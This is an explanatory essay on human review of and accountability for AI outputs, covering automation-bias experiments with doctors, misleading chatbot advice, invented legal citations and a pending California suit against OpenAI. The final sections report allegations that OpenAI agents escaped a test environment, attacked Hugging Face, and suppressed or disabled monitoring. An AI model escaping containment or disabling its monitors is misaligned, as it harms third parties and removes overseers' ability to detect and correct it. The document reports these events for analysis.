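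People's explanations of their own decisions are unreliable too, but a model's errors can affect more files. If a bank has forty loan officers, one who secretly distrusts freelancers affects a fortieth of the files, while a model with the same bias affects all of them. But the bank can give the model the same file a thousand times with and without the word "freelance". It cannot do this with an officer, who would remember the file. If someone thinks to test for an influence, the bank may be able to learn more about its effect on the model than on its staff.

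### What the industry asked for

More than 120 organisations and individuals replied to the consultation, according to the FSB's list (2026). Banks, trade associations and technology firms make up much of the list. It includes only a few groups that campaign for the public, such as Finance Watch and Better Markets.

In UK Finance (2026), the British banks' association broadly supported the FSB's approach and commented on clarity instead of proposing further requirements. In GFMA (2026), the Global Financial Markets Association also welcomed the consultation and said it appreciated the FSB's leadership.

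Banks have an interest in supporting an approach without a threshold, because examiners then cannot fail them for missing one. But there are also good reasons to avoid a general threshold for any of the five measures. It would reward banks for choosing a convenient test, and some would probably train or instruct their models to pass it. Principles, however, leave each bank to judge its own explanations first, and give an examiner who disagrees little basis for challenging that judgment. Supervisors could provide a firmer basis without choosing a number themselves by requiring each bank to write down, before it puts a model into use, which test of its explanations it will run, on which readers and which version, and what result would make it stop.

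## Doctors reviewing an AI system whose reliability was lowered step by step

When a bank or a hospital cannot explain an AI system's outputs, it can have people check them more closely. This helps only if the reviewers notice when the system is wrong. In November 2026, researchers published an experiment in which doctors checked every output of an AI system while its accuracy fell from 90 percent to zero, and most of the doctors did not notice the decline. The system was not a language model, but doctors and lay people have also followed wrong advice from language models in several recent trials. Some of these trials suggest what helps reviewers catch mistakes.

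### The heart-sound experiment

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to listen to 40 recorded heart sounds and classify each as normal or abnormal. An AI system recommended an answer for each recording. The researchers told participants that the system had been right 96 percent of the time in validation, but they had edited its recommendations by hand so that 90 percent were right in the first block of ten recordings, 60 percent in the second, 50 percent in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was badly wrong.

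The participants classified 81.5 percent of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58.3 percent in the last. The recordings had not become harder. Half of the participants also classified each recording before they saw the system's recommendation, and the accuracy of these initial classifications did not change significantly from block to block. In the first block, the participants would have been more accurate if they had accepted every recommendation. In the last three blocks, they were more accurate than the system but less accurate than physicians working without it.

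After the experiment, only six of the 48 doctors reported noticing that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) likewise reports that doctors struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

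Schlicker and colleagues think the later blocks show that the physicians could partly detect and override wrong recommendations. But the figures would look much the same if they had detected nothing. Suppose a physician is right 80 percent of the time on her own, and in a random quarter of cases she adopts the system's answer without thinking. Her accuracy is

0.25 × system's accuracy + 0.75 × 80%

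which comes to 82.5, 75, 72.5 and 60 percent in the four blocks. The first and last of these are close to the measured results, although this physician never suspects anything. She beats a failing system simply because she ignores it most of the time.

Anyone who knew the correct diagnoses could have spotted the problem by the end of the second block, in which the system made four mistakes. Half the recordings in each block were abnormal, and with that mix, a system with the advertised error rates would make four or more mistakes in ten recordings only about three times in a thousand. The participants could not count the mistakes because they had only their own judgement to check the system against, and the procedure that Schlicker and colleagues describe includes no feedback. They reviewed the cases one at a time and missed that the system as a whole was failing. A hospital would have found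 the failure by running a few recordings with known diagnoses through the system every week.

Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers may be better able than a doctor under time pressure to detect malfunctions, because they can track a system's results across many patients. They also think hospitals and developers may need to share accountability for the system's mistakes. In the experiment, participants may have been less careful than they would be in a clinic, because no patient depended on their answers and nobody had to justify a wrong one. But they were also free of the fatigue and competing demands that would make them less careful there.

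The decline was also unusual because it was fast, always ran in the same direction, and ended at zero. When there are only two possible answers, a system that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, provided the user knows it is always wrong. Real malfunctions are more likely to be partial and intermittent, and are probably harder to notice. The mismatched pictures appeared only in the last block, so the researchers cannot say how much of the drop in that block came from the pictures and how much from the wrong recommendations.

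### Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer

A common proposal for keeping reviewers alert, called cognitive forcing, is to make them commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned 24 of their participants to work this way. These participants classified each recording, rated their confidence, saw the recommendation and could then change their answer. The other 24 saw the recommendation first.

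The researchers expected the physicians who formed a view before seeing the recommendation to be better at rejecting wrong recommendations. In the last block, these physicians were right 52.1 percent of the time, compared with 64.6 percent for the group that saw the recommendation first. Because the groups were so small, the 12.5-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so on its own it could be due to chance. This result is not enough to conclude that forming a view first does harm, but doing so clearly did not prevent frequent errors in this group.

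A possible reason is that the participants' confidence in their own first answers, as they rated it, fell over the four blocks, although those answers were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that a physician who keeps disagreeing with a system that is supposedly right 96 percent of the time may reasonably conclude that she is the one making mistakes. If they are right, the advertised accuracy caused some of the harm, because it was the participants' only information about how far to trust the system and was out of date almost from the start.

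Other experiments give more support to forming a view before seeing the AI's suggestion. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnose skin conditions with the help of an AI model and various kinds of explanation. In both groups, people who saw the AI's suggestion first did worse when it was wrong. Physicians deferred especially strongly when they first saw an explanation written by a language model, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

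*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research that seems to favour the opposite order. In that research, computer suggestions improved diagnosis when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but made little difference afterwards. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion.

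Most of these findings are compatible if early advice has more influence than late advice, so that it helps more when it is right and hurts more when it is wrong. A bank that mainly wants good decisions from an accurate model might show the loan officer the model's summary first. If the bank wants her to catch the model's mistakes, she should read the baker's file first, although the summary then saves her little time.

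### Wrong advice from a language model

The heart-sound system gave a one-word answer, while a language model can add several persuasive paragraphs to its answer. The experiment's percentages therefore do not apply to language models, and it provides no evidence about the effect of explanations. But people reviewing a language model are probably in a similar position to the physicians. A loan officer whose bank has told her that a model is accurate, and who never learns which of its summaries were wrong, is no better placed than they were to notice a decline in its reliability.

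Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later documented it in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The review calls an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

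*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

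Physicians with unaltered recommendations scored an average of 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Only three of the six recommendations in the flawed set were wrong, so the loss on those cases was probably nearer 28 points, assuming the errors did not affect the other three. Physicians with the flawed set were also less accurate in their first choice of diagnosis, by about 18 points after adjustment.

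The trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians would be better off without a model that is sometimes wrong. The error rate of one in two is also far higher than anyone would accept in a working product. But the trial is evidence against the idea that training and free choice are enough, because these physicians knew that language models make mistakes and could have ignored the recommendations.

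### Why an explanation can raise trust without raising accuracy

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that separates the effect of an explanation from the effect of the answer. They gave 308 adults in the United States eight hard factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from "Theta", supposedly a new language model. Theta was right half the time, which the participants did not know. Its responses included an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

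| What came with the answer | Participants who agreed when it was right | Participants who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(In the first row, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

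Explanations made participants agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. They also made participants more confident in their own answers. When Theta was wrong, average confidence was 4.92 out of 7 without an explanation and 5.47 with one.

The explanations did not help because readers could not tell the good ones from the bad ones. On average, they rated the quality of justification in explained answers 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. This is unsurprising, because the researchers asked ChatGPT why a given answer was correct without telling it whether it was, and it wrote a fluent paragraph either way. A reader who treats such a paragraph as evidence will trust the model more without learning anything about whether this particular answer is right.

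Explanations may still help people get more answers right overall, because agreeing with a model that is usually right is a good strategy. Suppose Theta were right 90 percent of the time and people responded to it as they did in the experiment. They would answer about 63 percent of the questions correctly without explanations and 72 percent with them. But explanations would reduce the share of Theta's mistakes they catch from 22 percent to 17 percent. A student who wants answers might accept that, but it would make a reviewer worse at catching mistakes.

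More faithful explanations would hardly have helped these readers unless those explanations showed that Theta was guessing. The readers could not have learned Brazil's population from even an accurate account of Theta's internal workings.

Explanations are more useful to people who can check them against their own knowledge. Columbia DBMI reports that in the dermatology study, a language model's explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 percent when it was wrong. The primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong and the explanation was convincing. Medical students, who have less experience, deferred to wrong suggestions noticeably more than the physicians did.

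Expertise does not always protect people from an AI system's mistakes. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, although a fair number of the explanations contained errors. It also cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and adding visual explanations did not solve the problem.

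### Conditions under which review helped

In the experiments where reviewers caught more mistakes, they had either evidence from outside the model or a signal of when to doubt it, and enough time to act on that information.

The links in Kim and colleagues' experiment provided independent evidence. They lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78 to 68 percent when there was no explanation, and they raised agreement with right ones. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had links but did not open them. The people who opened links may already have been more careful, so the links may not explain the whole difference. 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. The sources in this experiment were also real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the sources a language model cites.

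Contradictions in an explanation can help people notice a wrong answer. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted the answers they were meant to support. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 83.3 percent of the time when the explanation was consistent, and still did so 69.7 percent of the time when it contradicted itself. Training a model to write more coherently may remove some of these clues without removing the mistakes behind them.

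A bank or hospital can also add its own signal of how reliable an AI system's output is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial reported in 2026, gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers derived the ratings and traffic lights from the judgements of three other language models. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

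This is promising, because the traffic light directs a reviewer's attention to the cases that need it. But the researchers tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. They also planted the errors themselves, and other models may catch a planted error more easily than a natural one. The light also cannot reveal a mistake that all four models share.

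Checking also takes time. People who opened Theta's links spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a question, about twice as long as people who had links but didn't open them. Someone who approves hundreds of an agent's actions in a day seldom has an extra minute for each one.

Reviewers need more than time to catch an AI system's failures. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment could replay each recording as often as they liked, and the sound gave them evidence independent of the system. But they rated their own skill at interpreting heart sounds at only 3 out of 5 on average, and they had no dependable signal that the system was failing. The mismatched pictures were meant to provide that signal, but most participants still didn't report a malfunction.

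The format of an explanation can matter too. Spitzer and colleagues asked 101 radiologists in the United States to diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group with step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI, while the other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy.

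The researchers believe that the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the diagnosis was right, but their data only partly support this. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw a list followed the top suggestion 80 percent of the time, an example of automation bias. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning followed the wrong diagnosis 30.4 percent of the time, compared with 30.6 percent for those who saw a single diagnosis, so the reasoning made them no better at rejecting mistakes than a plain answer did. It did make them somewhat more willing to accept correct diagnoses, and GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it wrote out its steps, up from 75 percent when it did not. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning remained after one statistical adjustment for the model's accuracy, but it disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases in which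 every format was right or every format was wrong.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a smaller benefit from a system that was not a chatbot. Among 76 dermatologists, average accuracy was 79.9 percent with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7 percent when explanations were added. With the explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

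The baker's bank could use several of these findings. The summary could link each figure to its page in the file, so that the officer can verify "seasonal income" in a minute without reading all 140 pages. A second model from another supplier could flag statements that conflict with its own output. The bank would also have to give the officer time to follow the links, and the links would not show her anything the summary leaves out.

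### Whether people and AI do better together

Reviewing an AI system's work is one way of combining a person with a machine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The exceptions tended to be tasks that people did better than the AI and tasks that involved creating content, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the paper.

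Most of those experiments predate the use of language models at work. Trials since then have usually found that a language model helps doctors, though often not enough to beat the model alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which those with a language model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In a later trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care than physicians without it, but they took longer and did not reliably beat GPT-4 alone.

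The pattern has continued in 2026. *AI Consilium* cites a meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues in which clinicians with a language model outperformed those without one, on average, on several kinds of diagnostic task. The benefit varied widely in size, and there was a substantial risk that unfavourable results had gone unpublished. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians working with AI again did not reliably beat the AI alone. GPT-4 alone also outperformed every group of radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues. The title of another 2026 paper summarises both sides of the evidence: *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

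These comparisons show that adding a human reviewer to an accurate system can make its decisions less accurate, as happened in the first block of the heart-sound experiment. They do not justify removing the doctor, however. Most of the trials used short written cases in which someone had already collected and selected the facts, which is a large part of a doctor's work. Average accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, although preventing one fatal mistake may outweigh introducing several harmless ones.

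Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight. The person and the system together should be more accurate than the system alone, or at least no less accurate than the person alone. The physicians in their study failed to meet the first standard while the system worked well, and the second once it had deteriorated. The first standard is hard to meet when the system is very accurate. The second is more useful for protecting against a malfunction, but it requires the hospital to keep measuring how accurate its doctors are without the system.

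Some researchers think that reviewers could do much better if they had a chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the pessimistic average in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis comes from too little attention to human learning. A bank could try this by occasionally planting a summary with a known error among the real ones and telling the officer afterwards whether she caught it. The results would also help the bank estimate how many of the model's real mistakes she misses.

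## Who answered for a chatbot's wrong advice and for invented court citations

Some mistakes get past reviewers, and many outputs reach the public without review, but someone may still have to answer for them. A Canadian tribunal decided who was responsible for a chatbot's wrong advice about an air fare, and judges in several countries have done the same for briefs that cite nonexistent cases, all without learning how the software had produced its output.

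### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply linked to another page of the website, where the airline stated that it did not accept such claims after the trip.

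Moffatt bought two tickets at the ordinary price, applied for the refund within a week and exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt then took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

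In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and carelessly made a wrong or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not say why. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

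The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one against the other. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, for a total of 812.02 dollars with interest and fees.

The airline gave the tribunal no information about what kind of system the chatbot was. It may not have been a language model, since the conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The missing information made no difference to the result, because a screenshot showed what the chatbot had told Moffatt and the airline's own page showed that it was wrong. The advice, to fly now and claim later, was also clear to a grieving customer. The decision does not mention anyone checking the chatbot's answers before customers saw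 them, and the only human review it describes took place after Moffatt had sent in the screenshot.

This case is a weak basis for general conclusions. In a message to a mailing list for academic lawyers, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially, though he expected many similar disputes. A better-prepared company might also have had a defence. Negligence law requires reasonable care, not perfection, and Rivers found a lack of care without discussing any evidence of how the airline had tested its chatbot. If the airline had shown that it tested 5,000 questions before launch and corrected every wrong answer about refunds, he would have had to decide whether that was enough, and if it was, Moffatt would have borne the loss.

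### Lawyers who cited nonexistent cases

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over an injury. His New York lawyers used ChatGPT for their research and filed a brief citing at least six nonexistent decisions, with invented quotations, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris. When their opponents and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

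Under the American federal rules, a lawyer who signs a brief certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the brief's legal claims. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes Judge Castel's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Castel held both lawyers responsible, the one who did the research and the one who signed the brief. He found bad faith largely because of what they did after the court asked about the cases.

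The High Court of England and Wales took a similar view in June 2025 in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* and a second case heard with it. In *Ayinde*, a trainee barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing claim. She denied using AI. The court reasoned that she had either made up the citations deliberately or used AI and lied about it, and that either could amount to contempt of court. In the second case, the client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had filed it unchecked. The court held that lawyers must check research whether they do it themselves or rely on someone else's, and it referred the lawyers to their regulators.

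In December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court acted on fictitious citations without establishing whether AI was involved. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) describes a criminal appeal in which a lawyer cited two fictitious cases. She admitted that she had not checked them properly, could not explain how they had got into her brief, and said that nobody had used generative AI to write that part. The court struck out the citations and the arguments that depended on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. Lawyers must verify their citations whatever tool they use, so the court did not need to know where the fictitious ones came from.

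Courts have also faulted lawyers who did not make the mistake themselves. In April 2026 a federal judge fined a California lawyer 1,001 dollars, mainly for failing to supervise a colleague who had filed invented citations, and made him circulate the order throughout his firm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026). In Delaware, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed 3,000-dollar sanctions on only two. The third, who was local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

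### The number of cases and the heaviest sanctions

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. His database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, including a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. The numbers seem to be falling: he logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, though these figures may rise as he finds more decisions. He attributes the fall mostly to better AI tools, and he does not consider the total very large.

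Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. A senior crown prosecutor cited a precedent that did not exist, and two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to a Guardian story quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026).

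Most of the people in Charlotin's database were representing themselves, as Hicks notes, so they had no licence to lose. Lawyers can lose theirs, and some of the penalties they received in 2026 were far heavier than the one in *Mata*. In November the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a lawyer for dishonesty about four invented cases and for other violations, including neglect of her clients (Court News Ohio, *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations*, 2026). In June a federal appeals court suspended an immigration lawyer for six months over a brief with invented material and false statements about his use of AI. The immigration courts then did the same (Mullane, *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney*, 2026). After a lawyer kept answering requests for corrections with more fake citations, a New York judge ended the case, a penalty that also falls on the client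 (Ars Technica, *Lawyer sets new standard for abuse of AI; judge tosses case*, 2026).

The largest sum in the tallies for 2026 is about $110,000 in fines and legal costs, from a federal case in Oregon. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* counts it in the first quarter, but ABA Journal dates the judge's opinion to 12 December, so at least part of the sum probably belongs to 2025. The same tally includes a $30,000 fine from the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, reportedly the largest that any federal appeals court has imposed for invented citations.

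In Ohio, in the immigration case and in *Mata*, the lawyers filed invented cases and also misled the court about them. A lawyer who files the same invented citation but admits the mistake at once can usually expect a milder penalty.

### Accountability without an explanation

These cases have every part of accountability in Bovens's sense. The airline had to justify its conduct to a tribunal that could question it, judge it and order it to pay, and a provincial court could enforce the order. Lawyers answer to the judge and often to a disciplinary body that can stop them from practising. Each forum wanted an account of conduct, either why the airline had published wrong information or why the lawyer had not looked up the case, and neither account requires any knowledge of transformers.

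*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language models, describes explainability without accountability as "description without judgement". In contrast, the airline and the lawyers were held accountable without any explanation of the model.

The mistakes were easy to prove, which made it easier to hold someone responsible. Moffatt could compare the chatbot's reply with a web page, and anyone can search a legal database for a cited case. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that an organisation can hardly answer for an output if it can't tell that the output is wrong. Errors are much harder to identify in a prediction, such as whether the baker will default.

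An explanation of ChatGPT would not have helped the lawyers in *Mata* much. A general explanation was already available, which is that a model produces likely text, and an invented case name in the right format may be likely. Chaturvedi and colleagues cite a proof that a model whose probabilities match its training data must invent facts at a rate that depends on how many facts appear in the data only once. Obscure court rulings are often facts of that sort. This gives a lawyer more reason to check a citation and does not excuse her if she fails to. Specialist tools don't remove the need to check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study in which legal research systems that search real documents before answering hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent.

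### When someone needs to know more about the model

After compensating a passenger, the airline still has to find the source of the mistake to keep the chatbot from misleading others. Suppose the chatbot is a language model that works from pages a search program selects, and the airline discovers 40 wrong answers about refunds in a month. Engineers rerun the 40 questions unchanged and get 35 wrong answers, then rerun them with the correct policy page inserted by hand and get 4. The search program is probably failing to find the page, so new instructions to the model would do little good. The engineers reached this explanation without looking inside the model, and it is only partial, but it is enough to choose a repair.

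Discrimination is harder to prove than a wrong refund rule because each output may look proper. If a model recommends refusing the baker partly because of her surname, the recommendation may still list sound financial reasons, and she has nothing to compare it with. Comparing groups of applicants or rerunning her file under other surnames may reveal a pattern, but may not show whether the model responds to the name itself or to something that often goes with it, such as a district or a foreign school. The two problems require different fixes and may lead to different legal claims. In credit cases, the law may also entitle her to reasons for the refusal, whoever is at fault.

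When several companies helped produce an output, the question is which of them should bear the loss. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish providers, who supply the model, integrators, who build the software around it, deployers, who use it, and overseers. Suppose the summary of the baker's file leaves out her best winter. If the bank's own software passed on only the first 100 of the 140 pages, the model never received the figures and the provider has a good defence. If the model received all 140 pages and regularly drops figures from the last third of long files, the bank has a case against the provider, unless the provider had warned the bank to use shorter files. The provider's position is weaker still if the fault appeared the day after an unannounced update.

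The baker should not have to sort this out. She dealt with the bank, as Moffatt dealt with the airline, and the bank can answer to her first and pursue its supplier afterwards. A contract may settle the dispute between the bank and its supplier without an inquiry into the cause, for example if the supplier has agreed to cover all losses up to a set amount. Otherwise the two companies need enough of an explanation to tell the cases apart.

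### California's suit against OpenAI

A pending lawsuit raises the question of how to divide blame between building a model and running it. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents had got out of a test environment. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, according to the complaint as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

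OpenAI both developed the models and ran the tests, so it has no separate deployer to blame, and the allegations concern both roles. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave unpredictably and destructively, and that it deliberately left out or removed safeguards while experimenting with them. It also alleges that the test environment was flawed, that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and that the company says it learned of its loss of control only from Hugging Face, days later. If another firm had rented the same models and run them in its own faulty environment, the allegations about the models and their safeguards would mostly concern OpenAI, while those about the environment and the missed signs would mostly concern the other firm.

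Bonta rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". If the court agrees, the state may not need to explain in detail why the agents acted as they did, because evidence of what OpenAI knew about its models and its environment could be enough. A detailed explanation might help OpenAI if it showed that the behaviour had a cause nobody could have anticipated. So far, a spokesman has instead said that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That reply may not help OpenAI's defence, because a danger that every lab has identified is easier to foresee.

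The state relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares. It wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the competition law. The state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly. No court has ruled on these claims.

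### The moral crumple zone

People can also blame human operators for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares these operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operators absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company that installed it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with.

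The lawyers in *Mata* do not fit this description. They chose to use ChatGPT, they could have looked up six cases in an hour or so, and nobody forced them to defend the fakes. The Delaware local counsel comes closer, since he took responsibility for a brief he had hardly had time to read, and the judge seems to have considered this in sparing him. The clearest example would be a loan officer whose name is on every decision and whose bank expects her to approve sixty summaries a day. She could not read the 140-page file behind each one.

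People who favour named signatories reply that without a named signatory, nobody has a reason to check. Willison (2026) quotes a related argument about companies on his weblog, that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. According to that argument, a company that could escape responsibility for mistakes by blaming faulty AI would have a reason to replace its writers, lawyers and doctors with software.

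This is convincing when the organisation shares the consequences. In *Mata*, the two lawyers and their firm were jointly liable for the fine. If only the loan officer can lose her job over a bad approval, the bank saves money by giving her too little time, and her signature protects the bank rather than the baker. It is fair to blame her for signing if she had the time to find the mistake and the authority to refuse.

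The evidence that sanctions make people check their citations is weaker than one might expect. Invented citations kept appearing for years after *Mata* made headlines, and Charlotin attributes the recent decline mainly to better software. Sanctions may still have deterred many lawyers, but nobody can count the fake citations they caught before filing. People without a lawyer account for most of the cases, and sanctions could do less to deter them because they may never have heard of any.

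### Records that make a decision reconstructible

Whoever has to answer for an output needs evidence of what happened. AEPROSER's *Response to Consultation*, a Spanish trade association's reply to the Financial Stability Board, distinguishes explainability from what it calls "reconstructibility". It means an institution's ability to recover the chain that connects the data, the model, the decision, the human oversight and the person who was accountable. For the baker's refusal, the bank would need to keep at least:

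- her file exactly as the software passed it to the model, with a note of any pages it left out;
- the instructions that accompanied the file, and any documents the software added;
- the version of the model and its settings, including the temperature;
- the complete summary, before anyone edited it;
- the pages the officer opened, the changes she made, her decision, and the name of the manager who set her workload and her authority.

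The bank has to keep the original summary because running the file again may not reproduce it. The manager's name matters for the crumple zone because a record that contains only the officer's approval makes her look solely responsible. Showing sixty approvals in a day also raises questions about her manager.

A user's instructions to a model can reveal more than any account of how the model works. In one of the English cases that Bot Mutiny describes, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it to write a victim statement that would secure the highest sentence and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. The court could reach that view from the officer's request alone.

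People who may later need the records can ask early that they be kept. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that in August 2026, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything relating to the Hugging Face attack. An agent should also be unable to alter the log of its own actions. Boone notes that, according to OpenAI, agents inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

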